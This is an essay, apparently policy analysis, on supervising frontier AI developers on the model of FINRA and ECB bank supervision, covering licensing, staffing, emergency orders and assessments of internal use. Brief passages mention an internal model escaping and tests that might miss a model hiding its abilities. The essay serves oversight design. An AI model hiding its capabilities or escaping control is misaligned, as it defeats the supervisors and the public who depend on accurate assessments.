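Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, prefers a private body under government supervision, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers. Thomas would require AI models to pass safety evaluations before a developer could use them, even internally. The main argument for a private body is that good AI engineers cost around $1 million a year, and Congress does not let government agencies pay that much. Google and Demis Hassabis, the head of its DeepMind laboratory, have backed versions of the idea.

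OpenAI published its own blueprint in June 2026. According to Khan (2026), the blueprint would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. If Congress copied only the rules of California and New York, a federal regulator would still have no clear power to send back a bad assessment.

Critics of a FINRA for AI worry about who would control it. *We Pay You to Slow Us Down* cites an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, it would fall to about one twenty-seventh of today's level in three years. A rule based on today's abilities would then cover much smaller companies, and the large developers that fund the body would have an interest in keeping the rule unchanged. Thomas would guard against this by giving independent members a majority on the board and letting the government set the threshold.

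Others object to the whole idea. The blog post *Experts Everywhere* (2026) quotes a proposal to copy bank supervision and asks why another body of experts would do better than the existing ones. In a Hoover Institution working paper, Koonin calls demands for oversight and mandatory testing a "predictable" institutional response and looks for achievable measures.

Daniel Tarullo (2026), a former Federal Reserve governor, makes the more specific criticism that Congress has never said how safe supervisors should make banks, so people can blame supervisors for almost any failure. An AI law that demands "adequate" assessments without defining the word would have the same defect. In the example, the law could at least require the developer to assess internal use as thoroughly as public use.

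### How well the bank model transfers

The regulator found the omission by comparing the settings where the developer's models work with those the developer has assessed. It did not need to estimate how likely an escape was. This is the best reason to copy the ECB, because AI regulators have so few reliable loss figures. A developer could still fill the gap with a few vague pages and change nothing, so the regulator would need to check the new assessment against the activity logs.

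The sequence would also help where governments already use stronger powers without clear standards. Thomas reports that the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable its Fable 5 model after release, and that the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. ARI complains that the administration regularly prevents releases without specifying its criteria. Under the ECB's sequence, a developer would know in advance what the regulator expected and get a written list of what it had to fix.

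Comparing companies works less well when there are only a few of them. The ECB reviewed 107 large banks, whereas the essay on continuous supervision counts three to six American companies at the frontier. Suppose each company independently has an 80% chance of overlooking some danger. At least one of 107 companies would almost certainly notice it, but with five companies there is about a one-in-three chance that nobody would. The real odds are probably worse because researchers move between companies and read the same papers.

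However, the regulator could spot the omission in the example without other developers to compare against. The developer tested its public model but not a more capable one with fewer safeguards, so the gap is visible from its own work. To find dangers that every developer has overlooked, the regulator would need outside researchers and its own list of dangers. Shorter deadlines and review before release would not help it find them.

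A developer also has less reason than a bank to look for its own risks, because most of the harm may fall on outsiders. This strengthens the case for supervision, but it also means that a regulator cannot copy the ECB's guide unchanged. Under that guide, banks assess what climate change could cost them. A developer could truthfully report that an escaped model would cost it very little, so the regulator would have to define material risk by the harm to other people.

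Bank supervision offers a partial precedent. Conti-Brown and Vanatta describe it as shared risk management, in which banks handle everyday risks and the government keeps control of the risk that remains. An AI law could divide responsibility in the same way, but it should leave companies liable for the harm they cause. ARI's blueprint does so, since developers that pass an examination get no immunity from lawsuits.

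An AI regulator would also lack the ECB's experience. When the ECB published its guide in 2020, its supervisory teams had been watching the same banks for six years. Close supervision would at least be affordable, because there are few AI developers. According to the essay on continuous supervision, the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff assigned to each of the eight largest American banking groups in 2014. Similar teams for five AI developers would need at most 100 people. The essay argues that these teams would rarely need desks at the developers' offices, since British bank supervisors mostly work from their own. The teams might visit to examine a model's weights, which would be safer than taking a copy away.

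A government can hire 100 people much faster than they can learn how a company really makes decisions. Shorter deadlines would give an inexperienced team even less time to understand what it was reading. Winter and Bullock's order of work seems right, because collecting information first gives supervisors some experience before they issue binding decisions. But supervisors who spend years with one company may come to see things as it does. The essay lists safeguards that Wills collected from other industries, including moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years and making them wait before they take a job with a company they supervised.

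Most AI expertise is inside the companies, so a regulator will find it harder to judge a test than to notice that nobody ran one. An official with ordinary training can see that the developer has no inventory of its agents. The regulator needs people the developer would also like to hire to judge whether a test would have caught a model that was hiding its abilities. At Thomas's benchmark, 50 such engineers would cost about $50 million a year, which a levy on companies with turnovers in the tens of billions could easily cover. Even with these engineers, supervisors would still see mostly what the company had selected and organised for them, so they would also need the right to run the model themselves. Review before release would put more pressure on these experts, because a mistake could either delay a safe model or let a dangerous one through.

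The most serious problem is that a late penalty cannot undo a release. ABANCA's climate assessment was still useful when it arrived 65 days late, because the bank still held the loans. If a developer publishes a model's weights, people can copy them within hours, and an internal model may already have escaped by the time the assessment is due. Even the eight-month timetable above would be far too slow to stop a release planned for next week, though the prospect of a penalty can still get a developer to deliver its next assessment on time.

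Only a check before use would meet this objection. GovAI's *Frontier AI Regulation* raised the possibility of licensing in 2023, and Thomas's evaluations would work in a similar way. The drawback is delay. If each review took three weeks and a developer released a model every four months, its newest model would be under review about a sixth of the time. Winter and Bullock oppose an early licensing regime that would authorise only systems proven safe, because nobody knows how to prove a very capable model safe and the rules would be hard to change later.

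A narrower check would avoid much of that difficulty. Before release, the regulator would check only that the assessment covers every required danger and setting, which it could do in a few days. It would not certify that the model was safe. For urgent cases, ARI proposes emergency orders that lapse after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend them. The court would require substantial evidence of severe harm that is present or imminent. Both measures could still miss an assessment that is complete but badly mistaken.

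Internal use needs a different trigger because it may have no release date. Kwon and Casper note that a model can move gradually from experiment to everyday work without anyone deciding to deploy it. The regulator could instead require an assessment of internal use before a developer gives a model certain permissions. The developer in the example could keep testing its new model in isolation, but it would have to submit the assessment before letting the model change the company's software, start a training run or access the servers that hold the company's other models.
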